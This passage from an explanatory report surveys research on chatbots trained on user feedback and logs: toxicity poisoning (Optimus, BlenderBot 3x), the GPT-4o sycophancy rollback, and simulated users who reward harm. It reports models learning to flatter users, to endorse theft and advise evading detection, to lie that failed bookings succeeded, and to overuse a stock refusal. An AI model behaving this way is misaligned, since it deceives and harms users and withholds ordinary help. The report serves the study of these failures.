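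The rate of abuse also matters. Zeng and colleagues' estimate of 0.90% of user messages is closest to the 1% row of the table. If a bot learned to copy its users with abuse at that rate, and the abusive users behaved like the simulated trolls, it would become more hostile to hostile users and hardly change towards anyone else. Higher rates are more likely during an organized campaign or on a small service that a few determined people can flood. If Tay learned from its users in this way, it would mostly have become rude to the trolls, unless their messages made up a sizeable part of its training data.

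The experiment also covered only one round of training. In practice, a developer would release the retrained bot, collect new conversations and train again. A bot that insults people might provoke more insults for the next round, or friendly conversations might gradually weaken the effect.

Both bots were small and old-fashioned even in 2023. Weeks and colleagues could not fine-tune ChatGPT or similar systems and lacked the computing power for larger open models. The biggest difference from modern assistants, though, is that their developers usually exclude users' messages from the training loss.

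### Later work on toxic training data

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, included a larger and more carefully trained model, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned it, along with BART and BlenderBot, on 40,000 exchanges, 30% of which had offensive replies. The exchanges came from existing datasets instead of a simulated log, and the models were trained to produce the reply in each one, whoever had written it.

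Toxic replies to toxic inputs rose from 8.8% to 50.8% in Llama-2-Chat, from 2.5% to 22.8% in BART, and from 4.6% to 14.2% in BlenderBot. On clean inputs, toxic replies stayed close to zero in all three models, so the increase depended on toxic input even more than in the 2023 experiment. This is probably because every offensive reply in the training data followed a context from the offensive datasets, while the friendly contexts from PersonaChat always had friendly replies, so the models could learn from the context when to be offensive. Llama-2-Chat's earlier safety training did not prevent it from learning to answer toxic inputs with toxic replies.

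Filtering also worked less well than in 2023. When Cheruvu and colleagues used their own classifier as the filter, Llama-2-Chat still gave toxic replies to 28.2% of toxic inputs. Deleting a bad reply does not show the model a better way to respond to an insult, so they replaced each flagged reply with a harmless one. A stock phrase saying that the bot was not sure what to say cut the rate to 0.9%, and kind replies written for the conversation cut it to 7.1%.

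They then added a training stage that made the replacement more likely and the original toxic reply less likely. This lowered the rates to 0.2% with the stock phrase and 1.2% with the kind replies. When they used OpenAI's moderation tool instead of their own classifier, the rates were 2.8% and 15.4%, so the method still depends partly on finding the toxic replies. They also repeated the 2023 experiment with DD-BART and disguised abuse. The rate of toxic replies to toxic inputs fell from 54.8% to 0.6%, compared with 18.1% under the best filter from the earlier study.

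A chatbot can also learn bad replies that aren't rude. In another test, Cheruvu and colleagues used replies that agreed with a hateful user, expressed prejudice or ignored signs that someone was in distress. A developer who looked only for insults and swearing would miss many of these. When such examples made up 10% of the training data, Llama-2-Chat's share of bad replies to the corresponding inputs rose from 13.1% to 59.6%, and filtering reduced it only to 44.1%.

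There is one argument for leaving toxic text in. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights from scratch, some on clean text alone and some on text that was 10% 4chan posts. The models trained on 4chan posts were more toxic at first, scoring 49.5 on a 100-point measure, compared with 41.4 for the others. After further training to prefer better replies, however, they scored 27.5 and the others 38.9. Li and colleagues think that models that have seen more toxic text represent toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. In dialog-based learning, the abuse comes after the model has learned to be polite and no later stage corrects it, so this result is a poor reason to train a model to imitate abusive users in a deployment log.

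Most of these experiments count toxic replies, which is a narrow measure of character. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, used a broader measure, giving models a multiple-choice personality test after further training on tweets. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 out of 100 after training on short, popular tweets, and to 39.7 after training on long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. An even mixture of the two raised it to only 29.4, less than either set alone, which makes it hard to say what changed the model. The tweets were also chosen for their length and popularity, not for abuse, and answers to a personality test may differ from how a model treats people in conversation.

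## BlenderBot 3 and 3x: training on public conversations that included abuse

Weeks and colleagues had to simulate abusive users, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, had data from real ones. In August 2022 it opened a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the American public. The following year it published the conversations that users had agreed to share and described a model retrained on them, BlenderBot 3x. Users were abusive or provocative in roughly a quarter of the conversations, yet the retrained model was better than the original on most of the measures Meta reported. The outcome depended on how the researchers used the conversations. Training the model to copy the users made it worse, and so did a clumsy attempt to correct the bot's replies to abuse.

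### The launch

BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion weights, could search the internet, and kept notes on the people it talked to. Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), said users had to be over 18 and agree not to provoke the bot into offensive statements on purpose. Hearing's *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (2022) reported that within days the bot was repeating Jewish stereotypes and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. According to Fortune (2022), Meta had warned that the bot could make rude or offensive comments and had said it was collecting feedback for that reason.

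Training on users' conversations can't explain those remarks, because it hadn't happened yet. On August 8 Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, added a note to the announcement saying that the company had collected 70,000 conversations and would use them to improve the bot. The remarks must have come from something else, such as the bot's original training data, its search results or the conversations themselves. They were also uncommon. Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate.

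The public talked to BlenderBot 3, Meta stored the conversations, and researchers later trained new versions on them and compared these with the old one. This order of events is known, whereas it is unclear what Tay learned and when.

### What the log contained

In 2023, Xu and colleagues analyzed 227,637 of the conversations, which took place between the launch and mid-November 2022 and contained about 5.2 million messages. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the bot's safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, flagged more than 5% of the messages in it. Of the conversations analyzed, 60,128 (26%) met this threshold. The label covers people testing the bot's limits as well as people insulting it.

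The 5% cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Lowering it to 2% raises the adversarial share to 42%, and lowering it to 1% raises the share to 47%. Conversations averaged 23 messages, so one flagged message is usually enough to reach the lower cut-offs, while a conversation of average length needs two to reach 5%. The classifier was also unreliable on this material. It scored 51 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 98 for a version retrained on labelled examples from the log. This comparison slightly understates the old classifier's accuracy, because it had screened the bot's replies during the conversations, so any unsafe replies left in the log were ones it had already missed.

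Paid crowdworkers then judged about 13,000 messages, with three people rating each one.

| Share of messages | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages rated good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Users' messages rated inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's replies rated good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot's replies rated inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The bot was four times as likely to give an inappropriate reply in an adversarial conversation as in a non-adversarial one. Xu and colleagues think this was mostly because users goaded it or were toxic themselves. Some bad replies may instead have provoked the user. Either way, the difference arose during the conversations, before any model was trained on them.

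At these rates, the whole log would contain about 31,000 inappropriate replies from the bot, three fifths of them in adversarial conversations, and about 250,000 inappropriate messages from users. A model trained to copy the users would therefore learn from about eight times as many inappropriate messages as one trained to copy the bot.

Publicity seems to have increased hostility. The small group of users Meta recruited through advertisements before the launch were much less adversarial. After the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Facebook and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues also think the design of a service matters. In the dialogue game LIGHT, where players earned points for good role-play, most players behaved well. The 26% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much hostility other chatbots receive.

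### Hostile users' ratings

Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and 31% did so at least once. Users who try to make a bot say something racist might also upvote slurs and downvote civil answers. Xu and colleagues checked this by having crowdworkers judge replies that users had already voted on.

In adversarial conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked, 76.6% of those without a vote, and 35.6% of those that users had marked as off topic. The figures for standard conversations were 91.7%, 84.8% and 38.8%. The order was the same in both groups, and Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from adversarial users was genuine. Crowdworkers approved of half of the replies that adversarial users had flagged as inappropriate and 44% of those that standard users had flagged, so most of the mismatch between adversarial users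 and crowdworkers looks like ordinary disagreement about what is inappropriate.

The likes may be a little less reliable. In adversarial conversations, liked replies were only about four points better than replies without a vote, compared with seven points in standard conversations. Some users may have liked a reply because it gave them the toxic content they had asked for. Liu and colleagues found weak evidence of this in two other chatbot logs, where the messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than the rest.

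A person can evidently insult a bot and still rate it honestly, so a developer who discards every vote from users who swear will lose useful information. But these are averages, which a small group coordinating its votes would hardly affect.

### Judging users by their record

Some users give false ratings, and Meta said in its announcement that it would use methods that learn which users to trust. These came from the SafetyMix study by Ju and colleagues, whose simulated trolls gave 80% of their messages the wrong safe or unsafe label. The basic method splits the data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses it to check the labels in the remaining part. It repeats this until it has checked every label. A message-by-message filter removes each label that doesn't match the classifier's prediction. A user-level filter counts how many of each person's labels don't match.

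An invented example shows why it helps to count disagreements per user. Suppose the classifier is right about 80% of messages. If developers check one message at a time and discard every label the classifier disagrees with, they will lose a fifth of an honest user's labels, all of them good. Now suppose everyone has labelled ten messages, the average in the study. The classifier will disagree with about two of an honest user's labels and about seven of a troll's. If the developers distrust anyone with five or more disagreements, they will catch about 94% of the trolls and wrongly flag only 3% of the honest users. Each check is unreliable, but ten together are fairly good evidence because trolls mislabel messages repeatedly.

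In the study, however, removing every label from suspicious users left the final classifier wrong on 23% of test messages, which was worse than filtering message by message. A fifth of the trolls' labels were correct, so removing them all also discarded good data from a training set of only about 200 messages. The combined method removed the worst users completely, then checked everyone else's labels one at a time. It found 83% of the false labels, compared with 68% for the message-by-message filter, and lowered the error rate to 12%. Removing exactly the false labels gave an error rate of 8%.

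Nearly half of the labels the filter removed were correct, but removing them did little damage. When the crowd contained no trolls, the filter raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

The method failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only subtle abuse and label all of it safe. The classifier that checks the labels is trained on data from the same users, so it learns to classify such messages as safe and flags few of the labels as wrong. The message-by-message filter caught 12% of these false labels. The user-level filters caught 63%, but the final error rate was still higher than with no filter, reaching 38% with whole-user removal. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because nobody in the data labels subtle abuse correctly. That can't be the full explanation, because removing all the false labels cut the error rate to 5% without adding any correct ones.

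This failure matters more than it might seem, because a log of users' messages without ratings looks much the same. Nobody has marked anything as unsafe, so by default every message counts as a good example. For a test on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, Ju and colleagues therefore used a classifier trained on other data, which that log's trolls had no chance to mislead. They scored each message x as

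score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x)

Here f(x) is the classifier's estimate that the message is safe, g(x) is its average estimate for the same user's other messages, and α sets how much weight each gets. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, combining the two estimates identified poor messages better than judging each message by itself.

User-level filtering made less difference with real ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' votes, and its output matched crowdworkers' ratings on 80.7% of test messages. Leaving out users whose votes looked untrustworthy raised the match rate to 82.0%. The gain was probably small because far fewer than half of the real voters lied persistently.

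Labels from paid crowdworkers worked much better than user votes. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker judgments reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user votes raised that only to 89.2%. In another comparison, about 1,900 crowdworker labels produced a better reward model than all 94,000-plus user votes. Crowdworkers also supplied the test labels, so the test favored models trained on their judgments. Even so, a developer with a few thousand paid labels needs to worry much less about how hostile users vote.

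### Copying the users or copying the bot

Xu and colleagues next compared ways of training a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on the log. The table shows the share of each model's replies that their reward model rated as good, and a score for how much the replies' wording overlapped with that of expert-written replies. Every model also trained on some extra public dialogues, including the one in the first row, which used nothing from the log.

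| Training targets taken from the log | Replies rated good | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the bot's replies | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot's replies, sorted by users' votes | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Bot's replies, sorted by a reward model trained on users' votes | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Bot's replies, sorted by the full reward model, good ones only | 90.3% | 16.64 |
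| Bot's replies, sorted by the full reward model, good and bad | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training on the users' messages lowered the quality score by about four points. This experiment is the closest real counterpart to the simulated toxicity injection of Weeks and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues caution that the abuse may not have caused the drop. They scored the models only on how well they filled the bot's side of a conversation, so a model that wrote like a human user might have scored badly even if every user had been polite.

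The comparison did not include a model trained only on well-behaved users' messages, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Xu and colleagues released a version of the data that leaves out anyone who ever triggered the safety classifier, so other researchers could run this test. The score also covers every kind of fault, including irrelevance and nonsense, so it could not show whether the model that copied users became ruder to hostile people, as the bots in the simulated experiment did.

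Training the smaller model to imitate all the bot's replies did no harm and may have helped slightly. Crowdworkers had found only about 1% of those replies inappropriate. Most of the replies also came from the full-sized BlenderBot 3, so the smaller model was learning from a larger one.

The big improvement came from sorting the replies into good and bad before training. Xu and colleagues trained the model on the good replies in the usual way and used the Cringe loss for the bad ones. At each token of a bad reply, this method picks another token to which the model gives a high probability and trains the model to prefer it. Using only the replies that users had voted on gave a score of just 85.1%, probably because so few replies had votes. A reward model can also label the unrated replies. Even one trained entirely on the public's votes, including the trolls' votes, raised the score to 89.5%.

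Sorting the replies clearly helped, but these figures probably overstate the gain, because in the best runs the same reward model both sorted the training data and scored the results. The overlap with expert replies, a more independent check, rose much less, from 16.29 to 17.48 after one round.

### Replies in the most hostile conversations

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the small models gave safe replies at four levels of hostility. At the lowest level, the classifier had flagged nothing in the conversation. At the highest, it had flagged at least 5% of the messages, and the reward model had rated the bot's original reply as bad. The failure rates below are much higher than the 2.4% that crowdworkers found in the log because the highest level was deliberately difficult and the models had no separate classifier to screen their output.

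| Training | Replies rated good | Safe replies, lowest level | Safe replies, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Bot's replies sorted by the reward model | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Plus unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Plus one stock safe reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Plus varied safe replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Plus varied safe replies, discouraged in safe conversations | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

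Training on the sorted replies made the model better at conversation in general but no safer when users were hostile. Its safety score in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. All the safety percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test conversations per level of hostility. With that many, a gap of this size could be chance, so the lack of improvement is more important than the drop. Xu and colleagues note that the reward model's scores reflected many qualities besides safety, and that some unsafe replies may have ended up among the good examples. If so, the model was learning to copy some of the older bot's bad responses to abuse.

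Discouraging the unsafe replies did not work either. The model often became incoherent, probably because it had learned which replies to avoid but not how to answer a hostile user. Xu and colleagues then kept each hostile conversation as context and trained the model to give a safe reply in place of the unsafe one. The first version always used the same reply: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?"

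With this change, 99.4% of replies were safe at the highest level of hostility. But the quality score fell to 39.7%, because the model had started using the stock reply in harmless conversations too. The researchers' remedy for hostile conversations, not anything the users had said, had made the model worse for everyone. Microsoft's Zo was similarly overcautious, but because of programmed rules rather than training.

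Two adjustments largely solved the problem. The researchers varied the safe reply and inserted a topic from the user's message to tie it more closely to the situation. They also added the safe replies to friendly conversations as bad examples, so the model learned where not to use them. The quality score returned to 90.4%, with 99.6% of replies safe at the highest level. The general shift towards evasiveness had become a conditional one that appeared mainly when users were hostile.

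This is good evidence for keeping hostile conversations and correcting the replies. The small model gave unsafe replies in more than a third of the hardest cases before it trained on any of the log, and deleting hostile conversations would not have changed that. Xu and colleagues did not test deletion by itself, but deletion did much worse than replacement in a later experiment by Cheruvu and colleagues.

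The figures above 99% need some caution because the updated safety classifier that picked out the unsafe replies for correction also scored the results. A polite change of subject easily counts as safe, so the scores mostly show that the model had learned when to change the subject. Doing so is reasonable when someone wants a racist joke, but it could be a bad response to someone who mentions a sensitive subject because they need help.

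### The full-sized model

To make BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues trained the 175-billion-weight model for three rounds on replies labelled good or bad using both the reward model and the updated safety classifier. They discarded the good replies from the conversations of any user who had sent unsafe messages, but could still use the bad replies as examples of what to avoid. This rule reduced the risk of rewarding a reply that only looked good, but it also removed examples of the bot staying civil under abuse.

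Crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original model's replies as good. This rose to 88.7% after the first round of training, then to 90.9% and 94.4%. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Xu and colleagues also put the new model on the public site, where users liked 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old model, and flagged 0.07% as inappropriate, compared with 0.15%. The public test covered only 957 conversations, so the difference in flagged replies is based on very few clicks.

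Training on a log in which a quarter of the conversations were adversarial thus did not make the model worse, but the crowdworkers saw only its replies to 213 conversations that the researchers had selected as safe. This test would not have shown whether the training had made the model more hostile towards hostile people while leaving it pleasant with everyone else. The evidence on hostile conversations comes from the small models, for which the reward-sorted training by itself brought no improvement.

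In the later rounds, the researchers had the newly trained model write replies, scored those replies, and trained on them. They did not release each version, collect a new log of abuse, and train again. The three rounds therefore also don't show whether errors build up or correct themselves when a company repeats the whole cycle, a question Ju and colleagues had left open.

### Changes in scale and method since 2023

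BlenderBot 3 is now a historical system, a small-talk companion far weaker than current assistants. Its makers trained it largely by sorting old replies into good and bad. Other researchers could continue to use its conversation log. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) studies signals that users give without voting. It reports that training for engagement had bad side effects, which using other signals reduced.

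By 2025 Meta was using ratings on a much larger scale. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples from the Meta AI assistant to predict whether a user would mark a reply with a heart. Users did this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then used these predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, as rewards for training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model wrote new replies during training and learned from those with the highest scores, so it was not trained to reproduce the users' words or the logged replies.

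Han and colleagues also handled hostile data differently from the troll filters of 2022. The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a bot that has just refused them. Filtering out the examples that caused this barely helped, so they kept the adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. This is simpler than deciding which users to trust, but it works only if the safety reward corrects for the errors in users' reactions.

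In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also dropped somewhat. It became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said "bye" about four times as often, because people tend to leave hearts on farewells. These changes came from what friendly users liked. Abusive users probably had little influence, because the system didn't count complaints and nearly all users give no heart, so an abusive user who gives none doesn't stand out.

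Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on BlenderBot 3x, returned to the idea of corrected replies in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, this time letting users suggest the corrections. They took follow-up messages from WildChat in which users had asked for something better. A model rewrote its earlier reply in response and was trained to prefer the rewrite. Because a hostile user could ask for a worse reply, the researchers discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, then filtered the rest for overall quality. On a test based on real users' requests, the model gained 23.4 points with both filters but only 2.5 without them.

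Along with harmful feedback, the noise they removed included material that wasn't hostile, such as poor prompts and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests. *WildReward* (2026), another study of WildChat, gives the example of a user who complains when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Such a complaint can be sincere, so a system that looks only for trolls may fail to remove it.

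Jin and colleagues also compared two training sets of the same size, one from 1,268 people and the other from 10. The model trained on the larger group's data did better. The researchers were interested in the variety of preferences, but drawing on many people should also limit how much any one person, hostile or not, can influence the model.

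## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: ratings that rewarded agreement

Collecting feedback from many people does not protect a model against a preference that most of them share. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and attributed this behavior partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nothing suggests that the people who gave those ratings were hostile.

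### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

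In the fuller of its two accounts, published on May 2, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI listed "fueling anger" among the ways the model tried to please users, so the phrase probably describes a chatbot that took the side of people who were already angry, for example with a boss or a sister, rather than one that had become hostile to its users.

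Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. This reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained of sycophancy in "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

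### How an extra reward can tip the balance

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its May 2 account was more specific. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies, and the weight of each signal affects the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

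This could happen without any change in the users, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal scores honest criticism one point above praise, while the thumbs signal scores praise two points above criticism. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, criticism scores 0.7 points higher overall (0.9 − 0.2). If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, praise scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 − 0.6).

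A lead of 0.2 points can matter a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed an idealized form of reinforcement learning in which the probability of a reply y after training is

p′(y) = p(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here p(y) is the reply's probability before training, r(y) is its reward, β sets how strongly training favors high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model praised bad plans 20% of the time before training. If β is 5, training with the first set of weights cuts that rate to under 1%, while training with the second raises it to about 40%. With the second set and a β of 10, the rate reaches 65%.

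According to the formula, this kind of training multiplies the probability of replies that the model might already give, so a model that almost never praised bad plans would hardly change. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training amplifies a bias toward agreement that raters have put into the reward. In their experiments, rewards often favored agreement with false beliefs. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training.

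OpenAI blamed the ratings only tentatively. It called its explanation an early assessment, wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part", and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account gives the weights or compares otherwise identical models with and without the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that the teams who examined the update identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

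The new signal may not explain all of the sycophancy. The March version was already sycophantic before OpenAI added the signal, although the company said in its first account that it also used thumbs data to shape its models more generally. Memory could also have produced some of the agreement through context alone. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question, with no training, raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

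### Why the tests missed it

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

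The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The users who tried the update liked it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test even if its advice is bad. Trial users may also have enjoyed each flattering reply without noticing the pattern, which became obvious once people compared screenshots.

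Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase in which users could give feedback. In its first account, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which may be hard. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant on heart reactions, could predict very well which new versions would earn more hearts, but warned that long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to model. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix.

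User approval can also influence a model through the company's decisions. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. If people who enjoy validation stay longer and rate more replies, more of each new version's ratings will come from them. This loop is plausible, but nobody has measured it at OpenAI.

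The episode is good evidence that users' feedback can help change how a deployed model treats everyone, including people who have never rated a reply, but it is not evidence that abusive users can do the same. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions abuse or coordinated voting, and the ratings that worried OpenAI expressed approval. To have a similar effect, hostile users would need a preference that was widespread among people who rate replies and different from what the other training signals rewarded.

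### Simulated users who rewarded harm

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when some users approve of harmful replies (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users.

In each round, the model replied to simulated users, and a second model rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used KTO, a training method that makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely, and started the next round with the updated model. The training targets were always the model's own replies, not the users' words.

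In each of the four settings, users rewarded something they shouldn't have. In therapy-style chats, they wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal. In the second setting, they asked about politics and liked agreement. In the third, they asked for advice on a risky choice that then turned out pleasantly. In the fourth, they asked for a booking, the booking tool failed without their seeing it, and they gave the model poor ratings if it admitted the failure.

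Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In one therapy chat, it praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it for gambling money, and advised on how to avoid detection. Results were similar with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion weights.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues also mixed users who would reward harmful replies, whom they called "gameable", with users who would not. Notes at the start of each conversation described the user's character and, for gameable users, included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior with them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

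How the researchers selected conversations may help explain why so few users were enough. Only the highest-rated 6.25% of conversations became positive examples. If the researchers ranked all users' conversations together, the gameable 2% of users could have supplied nearly a third of those examples. Real ratings can be similarly lopsided because few people vote.

### Did the harm stay with the users who rewarded it?

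In the main experiment with mixed users, how the model changed depended on the type of user. A clear cue distinguished the two types, and both gave better ratings when the model treated them differently. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable, and Williams and colleagues varied the cue.

The researchers first replaced the hints about gullibility with favorite colors, so that gameable users liked red and the others blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and faster than in the original version. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. When they removed the notes and made the two groups' messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled to target the gameable users in conversations with a single reply but had no trouble in those with two.

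In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with everyone else. Approval from gameable users therefore affected how the model treated people who would not have approved. The researchers expect these rates to depend on the share of gameable users, because when such users are rare, a model that can't identify them does better by avoiding harmful behavior.

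The behavior also spread to other subjects. A model trained only in the advice setting lied consistently when the researchers tested it on bookings. A change can therefore be limited to a particular kind of user and still extend well beyond the topics in the training data.

Standard tests largely failed to detect this behavior. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. A change aimed at 2% of users would have been much harder for OpenAI to notice than ChatGPT's flattery, which was visible to anyone who used it.

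These experiments show what can happen but not how often. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail or for users' harmful choices to reliably turn out well. They used only simulated users, partly for ethical reasons. These users wanted the wrong kind of help or could not see what the model had done, but they weren't hostile.

### Safety data and filters

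To protect the models, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behavior from standard safety datasets into every round of training. In some runs, these made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy chats, but it improved the models' scores on the benchmarks, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They had it judge the conversations using a simple question about harm, a written set of principles or a five-point scale. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected replies and trained the model against them. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

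In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let much of this through, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

More surprisingly, in therapy and political chats the filter removed most of the plainly harmful replies, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. A developer who deletes only the worst conversations from a log may therefore leave milder ones that still reflect the users' preference.

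Han and colleagues had a similar difficulty with real users, because their safety reward only partly offset the bias in users' heart reactions. They gave safety a weight of 0.3, and safety fell by about the same amount whether hearts had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. The lower weight was the better compromise, since it still brought 9.7% more hearts than the baseline while reducing helpfulness by 4%.

### Ratings from real users since 2025

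The closest real-world test of these ideas comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Anthropic collects from users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 Claude interactions rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude agreed that the user was the victim of a plot, and in others it wrote every message the user sent to a partner.

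All three kinds of conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that people had acted on Claude's words or judgments and regretted it, but they were still above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Users can give a low rating for a harm only if they notice it, and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy is likely to be grateful for the help. The ratings covered whole conversations, so Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the same people would have preferred a more careful reply.

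They then checked whether a reward model like those developers use in training shared this bias. For each of 360 invented prompts, they generated 32 replies and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose among them. The rate of potentially harmful choices barely changed as the model chose from more replies. The reward model was therefore less biased than the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

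The raters and their instructions also seem to matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta analyzed three datasets in which people chose between replies, and calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Margin for agreement, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
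| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

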